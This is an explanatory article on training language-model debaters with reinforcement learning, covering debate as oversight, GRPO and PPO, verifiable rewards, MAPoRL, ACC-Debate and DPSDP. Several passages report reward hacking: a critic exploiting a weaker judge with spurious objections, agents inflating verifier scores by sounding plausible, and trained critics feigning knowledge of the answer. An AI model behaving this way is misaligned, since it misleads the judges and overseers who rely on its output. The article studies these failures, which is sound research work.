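# Training language-model debaters with multi-agent reinforcement learning and correctness rewards

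## Background: two kinds of debate and the reinforcement learning used to train them

In multi-agent debate, several language models, or several copies of one model, work on the same question and respond to each other's text before the system returns an answer. There are two kinds. In collaborative debate, the models try to reach a better answer by reading one another's answers and revising their own over a few rounds, and they usually settle the matter by majority vote. In judged debate, the models argue against each other, and then a judge, sometimes a person but usually a weaker model, decides who wins. Judged debate is meant for supervision, since the argument should let the judge give sound feedback on work that it could not have checked alone.

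Either kind is called untrained debate when the models have only been instructed to debate. Developers can also train models to debate, usually by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. With several debaters, each model's score depends partly on what the others write, which causes most of the difficulties in the subject.

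### Collaborative debate

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets out the procedure that later collaborative systems mostly follow. Each copy of a model first answers the question alone. It then receives the other copies' answers and reasoning in its prompt and is asked to update its own answer. This exchange repeats for a fixed number of rounds, and the models' parameters don't change.

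One of the test tasks was arithmetic, with questions such as 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27. The right answer is 12 + 315 − 81 = 246. Suppose three agents try it. Agent A gets 246. Agent B miscalculates 15 × 21 as 305 and gets 236. Agent C works from left to right and gets 15,228. In the next round, B sees 315 in A's working, redoes the multiplication and changes its answer to 246. C sees that the other two multiplied first and also changes its answer to 246, so all three vote for the right answer. But A could instead have copied B's 305, and nothing in the prompt prevents that.

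Du and colleagues used three copies of a ChatGPT model of the time and two rounds of debate. Accuracy rose from 67.0% for a single agent to 81.8% on the arithmetic task, and from 77.0% to 85.0% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. These figures are now dated, but two of their observations have held up better. In some debates, every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote over the opening answers could not have done. The models also gave way to each other rather easily, perhaps because they had been trained to be helpful. Prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

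### Judged debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from a different problem. Developers often train a model by having people rate its outputs, but this stops working when the task is too hard for the raters. The paper proposes a game in which two agents see a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge then decides which agent said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss.

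Suppose two debaters answer the same sum, one with 246 and the other with 236, before a judge who can check one small step but cannot work out the whole expression. The first debater points out that 236 requires 15 × 21 to be 305, but 15 × 20 is 300 and adding another 15 makes 315. The judge checks that single addition and awards the win to 246 without evaluating the whole expression. In the collaborative version, agent B did well to switch to 246, but under the 2018 rules a debater that abandons its answer concedes the game.

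The scheme rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If the claim is true, the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. They say it has to be tested empirically in each setting, but they also use complexity theory to argue that debate could let a weak judge decide much harder problems. A judge limited to fast (polynomial-time) computation can verify solutions to problems in the class NP when someone supplies the solution. If two debaters play optimally, the same judge can reach the right verdict on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time. Most theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. The theorem assumes optimal play, which no training method guarantees.

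"AI Safety via Debate" reports one small experiment, in which two agents competed to convince an image classifier by choosing which pixels of a handwritten digit to reveal. The classifier, acting as judge, saw only those few pixels. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

The 2018 proposal was to train agents by self-play, with one model taking both sides and the judge's verdict as the reward. Irving and colleagues note that once trained, an agent can be deployed to state its answer without debating. Most later work skipped this training and prompted existing models to argue. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) report that earlier encouraging results came from human debaters and from models selected or prompted at the time of use. A previous attempt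 to train debaters had not made judges significantly more accurate, but their own self-play training did. Similarly, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) observed in *MAPoRL* that nearly all collaborative debate systems relied on the existing ability of off-the-shelf models to collaborate.

### Reinforcement learning for a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and samples one. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes this process in reinforcement learning terms. The model is a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The situation is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. A *rollout* is one complete response from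 the policy. The *reward* is a number that scores the rollout, and most work on reasoning gives it only at the end.

In each round of reinforcement learning, the policy produces a batch of rollouts, the rollouts are scored, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in good rollouts more probable and those in bad ones less probable. The scores can come from any source, including a program or a person. The model learns from its own attempts, whereas in ordinary supervised training it imitates text that somebody else wrote.

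The update uses a response's *advantage*, the amount by which its reward is above or below a baseline, because how good a reward is depends on the question. If a model already solves a problem nine times in ten, another right answer provides little information compared with a wrong one. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a baseline of 0.9, a right answer has an advantage of +0.1 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.9. The sign of the advantage determines the direction of the update, and its size determines the strength.

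Left alone, this process can ruin a model. It may find text that scores well for bad reasons, which is reward hacking, or stop writing fluent language. The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting from a *reference model*, typically a copy of the model from before the reinforcement learning began. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, write the objective as

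average of [ reward / c − KL(policy ‖ reference) ]

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and the constant c sets the exchange rate between reward and drift.

Since the model learns from its own attempts, it must sometimes succeed before it can improve. Clay and colleagues tested this by rewarding models only for producing one exact film quotation. A 7-billion-parameter model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it, while a 1.7-billion-parameter model that started at about 0.5% never did. Clay and colleagues argue that a denser reward, which gives partial credit for coming close, can solve this problem. In debate, the behaviour a developer hopes to reinforce, such as keeping a right answer when two confident peers disagree, may also be rare in an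 untrained model.

### PPO and GRPO

Two algorithms account for much of the work on training debaters. They differ mainly in where the baseline comes from.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO trains a second network alongside the policy, the *value function*, which predicts from the text so far how much reward is still to come. A token's advantage reflects how much better the rollout turned out than the value function predicted. PPO also limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.40 when the policy produced it, and the limit is 20%. There is then no incentive to raise the token's probability above 0.48 if its advantage is positive, or to lower it below 0.32 if its advantage is negative. Schulman and colleagues added the limit because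 repeated updates on the same batch often damaged the policy. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, training averaged 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 with no limit.

For a language model the value function is awkward. It is usually about as large as the policy, and it has to predict reward at every token although the reward arrives only at the last one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) therefore introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which does without it. By the count in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), that leaves two copies of the model in memory (policy and reference) where PPO needs three. GRPO has the policy answer the same question several times and uses the group's own average as the baseline. For response i with reward rᵢ,

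advantageᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy answers the sum from earlier four times and gets it right twice. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 246 | 1 | (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 |
| 246 | 1 | +1 |
| 236 | 0 | (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1 |
| 15,228 | 0 | −1 |

The update makes the two right responses more probable and the two wrong ones less probable, weighting all four equally. If only one of the four had been right, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and that of each wrong answer about −0.58, so a right answer is reinforced more strongly when it is rare. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every reward would have equalled the mean and the model would have learned nothing from the group, so some training runs discard such questions. Groups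 are larger in practice. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question.

A drawback of this basic form of GRPO is that every token in a response receives the same advantage. The response that ended in 236 followed the order of operations and computed 3 × 27 correctly. Its only error was in one other product, but all of its tokens receive an advantage of −1. This matters much more in a debate, where several participants develop an answer over several turns.

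### Rewards that a program can check

In many applications the reward comes from a model trained to predict human preferences. For mathematics and code, a program can instead compare the final answer with the key or run the code against tests, which takes fewer resources and is harder to exploit. *Tulu 3* (2024) gave this approach its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The best-known early demonstration is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek applied GRPO to a large base model with rewards only for a correct answer and a correct format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these reasoning tasks because it had seen their faults exploited during large-scale training. Models now score far higher, but the method is still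 in general use. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (October 2026) describes RLVR as an effective standard approach that is limited by its dependence on answers that are easy to check.

Correctness rewards in debate training can also come from a *verifier*, a model trained to estimate the probability that an answer is right. Park and colleagues train their debaters this way. A verifier can score a response without an answer key, but it is sometimes wrong.

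In standard RLVR, a single model learns to answer questions alone. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a mismatch with debate, and the group of four responses above illustrates the problem. Training lowers the probability of a response that answers 236 and raises the probability of one that answers 246, but the model never sees both answers, with their working, in the same prompt. It is therefore never rewarded for telling them apart or penalized for siding with the more confident one. In a debate, every turn after the first begins with such a prompt. Some skill probably carries over, since checking a peer's arithmetic is much like checking one's own, but a model that works alone gets no practice at deciding whether to give way.

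### Majority voting, the result to beat

The simplest way to combine several answers is to choose the most common one. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) made this a standard technique, applying it to the final answers from several independent chains of reasoning drawn from one model. It works because different mistakes in the sum tend to lead to different numbers, while sound derivations all arrive at 246. In an early result that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites, voting over 40 samples raised the score of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

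If each of five independent agents is right 60% of the time, a majority of them is right about 68% of the time, and with 25 agents the figure is about 85%. Even if each agent is right only 30% of the time, the right answer tends to win the vote when the other 70% is spread thinly over many wrong answers. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that if the right answer is the most probable one, by however small a margin, a vote among enough independent agents will almost certainly pick it. With four possible answers and a lead of 20 percentage points, the paper's main guarantee starts above 100 agents, so for the handful normally used, it explains why voting helps better than it predicts how much. Voting can also lower accuracy when a wrong answer is the most probable. If each agent has a 60% chance of giving the same wrong answer and a 40% chance of giving the right one, a vote among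 five is right only about 32% of the time.

Voting is the natural baseline for collaborative debate because the agents begin by answering independently, and a vote can be taken on those answers without generating more. Choi and colleagues therefore treat voting as debate with zero rounds. Comparing debate only with a single agent doesn't separate any gain from discussion from any gain from voting. Each further round requires every agent to read a longer prompt and write another answer, so five agents revising for two rounds produce 15 answers, while a vote needs only five.

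Du and colleagues did include a vote in their 2023 tests. It scored 69.0% on arithmetic against 81.8% for debate, and 81.0% on GSM8K against 85.0%. The arithmetic gap is substantial, but the GSM8K gap is about as large as the error margins they report. Choi and colleagues ran a broader comparison two years later, with five agents, seven benchmarks and two small open models. Average accuracy came out as follows, where each debating agent saw all the others' answers:

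| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, 3 rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Majority vote, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The vote did better than debate on average for both models, and longer debates did worse than short ones. On arithmetic, where debate had looked best in 2023, the Qwen model scored 99% with the vote, 76% after two rounds of debate and 67% after five. Results were more mixed across individual benchmarks, and two rounds of debate beat the vote by two or three points on commonsense questions with the same model. Still, untrained agents in these tests often talked each other out of right answers. That fits a proof by Choi and colleagues that, in an idealised model, untrained debate does not change an agent's average belief in the right answer. Debate is worth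 the extra computation only if it turns wrong answers into right ones more often than it does the reverse.

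## Debate written as a multi-agent reinforcement-learning problem

To reward the revisions that make debate worthwhile, a developer must first specify what each agent sees, what it can do and how it is rewarded. Each agent's reward also depends on what the others write, so debate is a game in the game-theoretic sense.

### The parts of the game

The usual template is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which fits debate with little change. In a Dec-POMDP, each agent chooses its own actions (decentralised) and may see only part of the situation (partially observable), and the next situation depends only on the present one and the agents' current actions (Markov). *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applied the template to teams of language models that write articles and code.

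The *state* is the question plus the transcript so far. At the start of the second round of the earlier arithmetic debate, the state is the sum and three worked solutions, which end in 246, 236 and 15,228. Each turn adds new responses to the transcript, so the only randomness comes from sampling the text. The answer key can count as a hidden part of the state, since the reward depends on it and no agent observes it.

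An agent's *observation* is the part of the state that its prompt contains, and designs vary considerably in what they include. In MAPoRL, the system of Park and colleagues, each agent reads every earlier response by every agent. In the two-agent debates of *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026), each agent sees only the previous round. In *MARTI* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), reasoning models exchange final answers but not the long thinking behind them, so a peer has less reasoning to check. The formal definition of an observation in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) also includes the length of the context window, which becomes a constraint once several agents have written for several rounds.

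The *action* is a whole response, though it could instead be a single token. An agent choosing tokens has relatively few options at each step but must take a great many steps before any reward arrives. Treating whole responses as actions shortens a debate to a few steps but makes the number of possible actions enormous. Liu, Liang and colleagues describe this trade-off and chose whole responses, partly because a reward for a single token usually means little. The optimiser still has to adjust token probabilities, so MAPoRL scores the whole response and uses a value function to spread that score over the tokens.

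The *order of turns* can be sequential or simultaneous. In a simultaneous turn, all agents answer before seeing each other's new responses. The game *ends* after a fixed number of turns, usually with a vote if the debate is collaborative.

That leaves the *reward*, which determines what kind of game the agents are playing. Write y for the right answer, and 1[…] for a quantity that equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. In a cooperative game every agent receives the same reward, for example

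r₁ = r₂ = … = rₙ = 1[majority answer = y]

In a constant-sum game, such as judged debate between A and B, the rewards always add up to the same total:

r_A = 1[judge picks A],  r_B = 1 − r_A

Everything between these extremes is a mixed game, in which the agents' interests overlap without coinciding. The simplest case rewards each agent for its own answer:

rᵢ = 1[answerᵢ = y]

Suppose three agents finish on 246, 236 and 236, and the correct answer is 246. Under the cooperative reward all three get 0, so the first agent would have gained by convincing a peer. Under the mixed reward they get 1, 0 and 0, and the first agent loses nothing by leaving the others wrong. But under the cooperative reward, if two agents are reliably right, the third gets the full reward whatever it writes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists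 this free-riding as a problem that the shared reward of Liu, Liang and colleagues does not directly address.

The constant-sum formula does not contain y, so the truth affects the reward only through the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to judged debate, describes an earlier experiment on mathematics. In that experiment, the answering model became more accurate while its critic learned to exploit the weaker judge with spurious objections.

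### MAPoRL's version of the game

Park and colleagues take the collaborative debate procedure of Du and colleagues and write it as a recursion. Let q be the question and sₜᵢ the response of agent i in turn t. Then

s₁ᵢ = LLMᵢ(q)

s₍ₜ₊₁₎ᵢ = LLMᵢ(q, followed by every agent's responses from turns 1 to t)

With a single agent, the recursion describes a model that repeatedly corrects itself.

Each agent has its own parameters for each turn, so three agents debating for three turns need nine sets. The first turn involves solving the problem and later turns involve comparing solutions, which gives some reason to let the parameters specialise by turn. To make this practical, MAPoRL trains adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a model whose original weights stay fixed.

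The reward for a response combines the verifier's score for that response with the scores of later responses by all agents. The agents' rewards therefore overlap but differ, which makes the game mixed. MAPoRL optimises them with a multi-agent form of PPO, and each agent has a value function for each turn:

V(text so far) = average of [ R(finished response) − λ × drift over the tokens still to come ]

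R is the reward, given at the response's last token, drift is the KL divergence from the reference model, and λ is the weight of the drift penalty. The formula looks like that of ordinary PPO, but R now includes scores for text that other agents have yet to write. When agent A is halfway through its first solution, its value function has to predict a reward that depends on how B and C will respond to that solution. If B learns to check multiplication more carefully, the correct prediction for A changes even if A's policy stays the same.

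MAPoRL's scores come from a learned verifier, which estimates at each token the probability that the solution will end in the right answer. The alternative is an exact checker that compares the final answer with the key. Zhang and colleagues use one to score every agent's answer in every turn of a debate, and Liu, Chen and colleagues give +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. (With GRPO, ±1 has the same effect as 1 and 0, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference.)

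A verifier can score answers without an answer key, although it needs labelled examples for its own training. It also returns graded scores: an exact checker gives 0 to two wrong answers, 236 and 15,228, while a verifier might give 0.3 to the first and 0.02 to the second. Graded scores are more informative, but the answer in a complete response is either right or wrong, so an intermediate score reflects the verifier's uncertainty rather than partial merit. An agent can raise such a score by making its response look more plausible.

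The example Park and colleagues use to illustrate their method happens to show the risk. Three agents must find how many terms of the sequence 3, 8, 13, … add up to 715, and their verifier scores go from 0.99, 0.51 and 0.18 in the first turn to 0.85, 0.98 and 0.99 in the third. But the problem has no answer, because the first 16 terms add up to 648 and the first 17 to 731. The scores may well be invented for the diagram, but a real verifier could make the same mistake, which an exact checker with a correct answer key would avoid.

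### Why train both partners? A two-turn model

Park and colleagues argue that training one agent beside an unchanging partner is not enough to produce collaboration. They support this with a small game in which an agent chooses each turn to *collaborate*, which stands for offering an exploratory idea or a partial solution, or to *act alone* with a conventional approach. Acting alone is more likely to produce a right answer immediately, so its reward, R_ind, is higher than the reward for collaborating, R_col. After enough collaboration, the agents reach *synergy* and each receives a larger reward, R_syn, for a nearly certain solution.

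Take R_syn = 1, R_ind = 0.6 and R_col = 0.4, with two agents and two turns. If both collaborate in the first turn, both get the synergy reward in the second. Otherwise the best choice in the second turn is to act alone. An agent's total reward is then:

| | Partner collaborates first | Partner acts alone first |
|---|---|---|
| Agent collaborates first | 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 |
| Agent acts alone first | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |

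Suppose first that the partner is fixed and collaborates with probability π. Collaborating is the better choice if

(R_syn − R_ind) × π ≥ R_ind − R_col

The left side is the expected gain from synergy, and the right side is the immediate loss from trying for it. With these numbers, 0.4π must be at least 0.2, so the agent should collaborate only if its partner does so at least half the time. With a partner that collaborates 40% of the time, collaborating earns 1.16 on average and acting alone earns 1.2, so training will correctly teach the agent to act alone.

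Now suppose both agents learn. Park and colleagues add an entropy term, a bonus for keeping one's choices random, and ask what happens as that bonus shrinks towards zero. At first each agent chooses almost by coin toss. As the bonus falls, each leans towards whichever option does better against a partner that tosses a coin, and this gives the other more reason to lean the same way. The agents end up collaborating if

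R_syn > 3R_ind − 2R_col

This is the fixed-partner condition with π set to one half and a strict inequality. For the rewards above, the right side is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1, which equals R_syn, so the condition fails and neither option has an advantage. The main text of the paper prints a looser condition, R_syn > max(3R_col − 2R_ind, 2R_ind − R_col), but its first term has R_col and R_ind the wrong way round, as the paper's proof shows. These rewards would satisfy the printed condition because its right side is 0.8. By the second term, mutual collaboration is stable once the agents have reached it, since R_syn + R_col = 1.4 is more than 2R_ind = 1.2.

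A small increase in R_col, to 0.5, gives co-training a clear advantage. It lowers the fixed-partner threshold to 25% and the right side of the co-training condition to 0.8. An agent trained beside a fixed partner that collaborates 20% of the time still learns to act alone, while two co-trained agents learn to collaborate. Raising R_syn has a similar effect, which Park and colleagues cite as a reason for adding bonuses to their reward.

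Co-training helps when the available partner collaborates less often than the threshold and the threshold is below one half. If the partner already collaborates more often than the threshold, training against it without updating it would be enough. If R_col is only 0.3, the threshold is 75% and co-trained agents learn to act alone, even though mutual collaboration would give each of them a reward of 1.3 instead of 1.2.

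Park and colleagues also ran simulations with 10 and 20 turns. They set a fixed partner to collaborate 50%, 60% or 70% of the time and calculated the best policy against it, which mostly avoided collaboration. For two adapting agents, they calculated an equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither agent gains by changing its own. They did this by working backwards from the last turn with a small entropy bonus. These agents collaborated much more, starting from the first turn. Park and colleagues explain that collaborating early is worthwhile when agents can expect high collaboration later.

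These calculations involved no language model, and the game leaves out most of what makes debate difficult. Its agents know the rewards and respond to them perfectly. Real models can't select collaboration directly, and must learn from noisy scores which kinds of text help their peers. Most importantly, a partner in the game can fail to help but can't mislead. The game therefore can't reproduce the main problem in the untrained debates of Choi and colleagues, where agents talked each other out of right answers.

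The definition of synergy also matters. The paper's text pools the collaborative actions of all agents and sets the two-turn threshold at one, so a single contribution should be enough. But the payoffs behind both conditions require a contribution from each agent. If one contribution were enough for synergy in the second turn, the first condition would reverse. With rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0.4, an agent should then collaborate only if its partner does so *at most* half the time, because otherwise it can leave the work to the partner. If the longer simulations used the pooled count, some of the low collaboration beside a fixed partner may be free-riding.

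### Training on preference pairs

MAPoRL is an online method, meaning that the current agents hold new debates throughout training and learn from them. Two related methods hold the debates first and turn them into pairs of responses, one better and one worse, to the same prompt. Both then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

−log σ( β × [ log(π(z⁺) / π_ref(z⁺)) − log(π(z⁻) / π_ref(z⁻)) ] )

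Here z⁺ is the better response and z⁻ is the worse one. The terms π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model assign to a response. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how closely the trained model stays to the reference. The loss falls as z⁺ becomes more probable relative to z⁻. DPO needs no value function and generates no text during training. The main difficulty in applying it to debate is deciding which response was better.

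Estornell, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *ACC-Debate*, train a team of two: an actor, which gives the answers, and a critic, which comments on them. The actor answers, the critic responds, and the actor revises with its own last answer and the criticism in view. They define the value of any response z along the way as

r(z) = probability that the actor's final answer is right if the debate continues from z

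and estimate it by playing the debate forward a step and checking the results.

*ACC-Debate* steers the agents towards right and wrong answers instead of sampling many responses at each point and pairing the best with the worst, because on hard questions a weak model might produce no good ones. At each round, the agents respond once normally, once with the right answer in the prompt and an instruction to support it, and once with a wrong answer and the same instruction. If the response steered towards the right answer has a value at least ε higher than the normal one, it becomes z⁺ and the normal response becomes z⁻. If the response steered towards the wrong answer has a value at least ε lower than the normal one, the normal response becomes z⁺ and the steered one becomes z⁻. When neither difference reaches ε, the method discards the example.

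Suppose the actor's normal response to the arithmetic question keeps the answer 236, and debates that continue from it reach 246 two times in ten. With 246 in its prompt, the actor finds the error in 15 × 21, and debates that continue from this response reach 246 seven times in ten. The difference of 0.5 exceeds the threshold ε = 0.3, so the pair goes into the training set. The actor then learns to produce the second kind of response from a prompt that does not contain the answer. Steering supplies examples of behaviour that might be too rare for ordinary reinforcement learning to reinforce.

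The training has a drawback, which shows in the sample debates that Estornell and colleagues print. They observe that untrained critics agree too readily and that trained ones object more often and in more detail. But their trained critics also write about "the correct answer" as if they had been told it, as a steered critic would. In one biology example, the trained critic confidently backs an answer that the paper marks as wrong. The critic seems to have learned to sound as if it knows the answer, along with whatever skill it gained at finding errors.

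Yuan and Xie (2025) introduce the second method, DPSDP (direct policy search by dynamic programming), in *Reinforce LLM Reasoning through Multi-Agent Reflection*. It also has an actor and a critic. Because the two take turns and share one goal, Yuan and Xie treat them as a single decision-maker in an ordinary Markov decision process. The actor receives a reward of 1 for each right answer, and a move's *Q-value* is the expected number of right answers from that move onwards.

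The ideal version of the algorithm improves the last move first, then the move before it, assuming the improved last move will follow, and so on back to the start. The practical version uses only three moves: an answer, feedback and a revised answer.

1. The reference models play one complete exchange for each question.
2. At each of the three points in the exchange, the model whose turn it is writes eight alternative responses.
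3. First answers and revised answers get an estimated Q-value of 1 if they are right and 0 if they are wrong. To score a piece of feedback, the reference actor writes a revision in response to it, and the feedback gets credit if the revision is right.
4. At each point the method forms at most one pair, from a response that scored higher and one that scored lower. The actor trains on the pairs of answers and the critic on the pairs of feedback.

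Suppose, for example, that the first answer is 236 and step 2 produces eight critiques of it. If the actor changes the answer to 246 after one critique and keeps 236 after another, those two critiques can form a pair. The estimate is rough, since a vague critique followed by a lucky revision counts as much as one that identifies the faulty product. First answers get no credit for being easy to correct. Yuan and Xie justify this shortcut by observing that few first answers later changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

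Branching at each point in the exchange, instead of sampling complete exchanges, gives the critic several attempts at the same faulty answer, but the measured benefit was small. On MATH 500, a set of competition problems, branching raised the accuracy of a vote over five successive answers from 61.6% to 63.2% for a Ministral model with 8 billion parameters and from 57.6% to 58.4% for a Llama model of the same size. It made almost no difference on the easier GSM8K problems. The method also depends on first training both agents to imitate feedback and revisions by a more capable model, because the base models were poor at using criticism.

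DPSDP's agents receive only the latest answer and the feedback on it, so a pair trained on one revision can revise for any number of rounds. When Yuan and Xie gave the trained agents the full history, accuracy on MATH 500 under the same vote fell slightly, from 63.2% to 62.6% for Ministral and from 58.4% to 57.2% for Llama. The agents had never trained on prompts that contained the history, so these results do not show that it is useless.

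*Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) describes a more general setup in which a person or an AI compares two complete interactions and picks the better one. This suits tasks where nobody can write down a reward, but the choice alone doesn't show which response made one interaction better. *ACC-Debate* and DPSDP determine this by continuing the exchange from particular responses.

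The main disadvantage of preparing the data in advance is that the partner in the data stays fixed. DPSDP's critic trains on criticism that helped the reference actor, but the actor has changed by the end of training. Yuan and Xie leave an online version to future work. *ACC-Debate* partly addresses this by training the critic while the actor stays fixed, then training the actor against the new critic. It can repeat the cycle with new debates, but Estornell and colleagues found that one cycle was usually enough and that a second sometimes reduced accuracy.

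### Weights, partners and turn order

Separate weights let agents specialise but require more memory and computation. Zhang and colleagues gave each of three agents its own machine with eight GPUs, for models of at most 3 billion parameters. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes a setup that needs less hardware, in which each of three debaters has its own adapter and trains on a single GPU, with the underlying model's weights compressed to four bits.

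At the other extreme, one set of weights can fill every role. Liu, Chen and colleagues train a single policy both to solve problems and to judge between conflicting solutions. The policy answers each question several times, and the method keeps only questions that received both right and wrong answers. These conflicting answers are then used for debate training. Training a model on its own mistakes takes little compute, but a different model might make mistakes that this training doesn't cover.

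Yuan and Xie compared the two options directly by training one model as both actor and critic. The figures are again for a vote over five successive answers.

| Base model | Weights | MATH 500 | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro Math | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | Separate | 63.2% | 89.1% | 54.2% | 27.0% |
| Ministral-8B | Shared | 59.6% | 90.4% | 54.9% | 26.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Separate | 58.4% | 88.4% | 58.0% | 23.0% |
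| Llama-3.1-8B | Shared | 54.8% | 87.6% | 57.3% | 21.5% |

Separate models did better on the harder sets, MATH 500 and OlympiadBench. Yuan and Xie suggest that sharing weights helps on easier problems, since learning to criticise may also improve the answers, but in this table only the Ministral results support this. Separate models also have an advantage in this comparison because two models have twice as many parameters as one.

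Li, Su and colleagues (2025) use an intermediate design in *Advancing Collaborative Debates with Role Differentiation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, where roles start out random and training shapes them. Each role is an embedding, a list of numbers learned along with the task, and another part of the training objective pushes the agents to behave differently. Training still has to distinguish roles when agents share weights. *Stronger Together* points out that GRPO's usual way of grouping responses fails in multi-agent systems because the prompts differ by role and turn.

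The two-turn game suggests that an agent trained beside a fixed partner may learn little about collaborating. Estornell and colleagues ran a related test that bears on how much a co-trained agent depends on its partner. They separated a trained pair and matched each member with an untrained partner. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Llama-3 agents scored 81.1% after five rounds with neither agent trained, 83.4% with only the critic trained, 86.7% with only the actor trained, and 88.7% with both trained. The trained actor therefore kept most of the gain when paired with an untrained critic. This was a reading task with one agent responsible for the answer, so the result may not carry over to debates where the agents have equal roles.

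Co-trained agents can also become too used to each other. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* prepares agents for unreliable partners by training them in the presence of an adversarial one, and compares them with agents trained side by side, each with ordinary PPO. In three-round debates on GSM8K between small Qwen models and the partners they had trained with, the adversarial version left accuracy before the debate unchanged and slightly lowered accuracy after it.

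Turn order affects how fast a debate runs and what information each agent has. Agents that respond simultaneously can generate text in parallel, but each is reacting to answers that its peers may be abandoning. In a sequential debate, the second speaker always responds to the current answer. Estornell and colleagues compare their version to a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. *MADA-RL* (2026) combines the two approaches. Several generators answer in parallel in the first round, and in later rounds critics revise using all the previous round's answers.

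Liu, Liang and colleagues found that two agents took 2.1 seconds per writing task when working in parallel and 4.3 seconds when working in sequence. When the task was to write an introduction from a paper's abstract, untrained agents earned 87.7% of the maximum reward in sequence and 59.6% in parallel, apparently because the second agent in the sequence could fit its text to the first agent's. After training with a shared reward, the parallel agents earned 93.1% and still took 2.1 seconds. The reward measured only simple features such as length, shared vocabulary and linking words, which two agents can learn to match without reading each other's text, whereas a debater still needs to see a peer's multiplication to decide whether it is right.

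## How agents change their minds in debate, and what correctness training adds

The proof that untrained debate leaves an agent's average belief unchanged uses a model simple enough to work through by hand. Adding one term to this model gives a condition under which training would make debate worthwhile.

### Debate as counting

Choi and colleagues represent an agent's opinion as a list of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with counts (3, 2) has three units of support for the right answer and two for a wrong one. Its belief in the right answer is that answer's share of the total, 3/5 = 0.6. The total determines how firmly the agent holds its opinion. Counts of (30, 20) give the same belief, but a few new answers would hardly change it.

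In each round, every agent draws a set of answer probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution defined by its counts, then samples an answer from those probabilities. The overall chance of each answer is still its share of the counts. The agent then reads its neighbours' answers and adds one to an answer's count for every neighbour that gave it. The paper defines an agent's neighbours as the agents whose answers it can see, including itself.

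Suppose the agent with counts (3, 2) has four neighbours whose beliefs average 0.6. On average, 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 of them give the right answer, so the agent's expected belief after the update is

(3 + 2.4) / (5 + 4) = 5.4 / 9 = 0.6

This is where it started, and other numbers give the same result. Let p be the agent's belief, S its total count, n the number of neighbours and p̄ their average belief. The agent's count for the right answer is pS, so

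expected new belief = (pS + n p̄) / (S + n)

If p̄ = p, the right side is p(S + n) / (S + n), which equals p. A quantity is a *martingale* if its expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value. A gambler's money in a fair game is the usual example.

Individual debates still move the agent, as a gambler still wins and loses. If each of the four neighbours has a belief of exactly 0.6, the possible outcomes are:

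| Right answers among the four | Chance | Agent's new belief |
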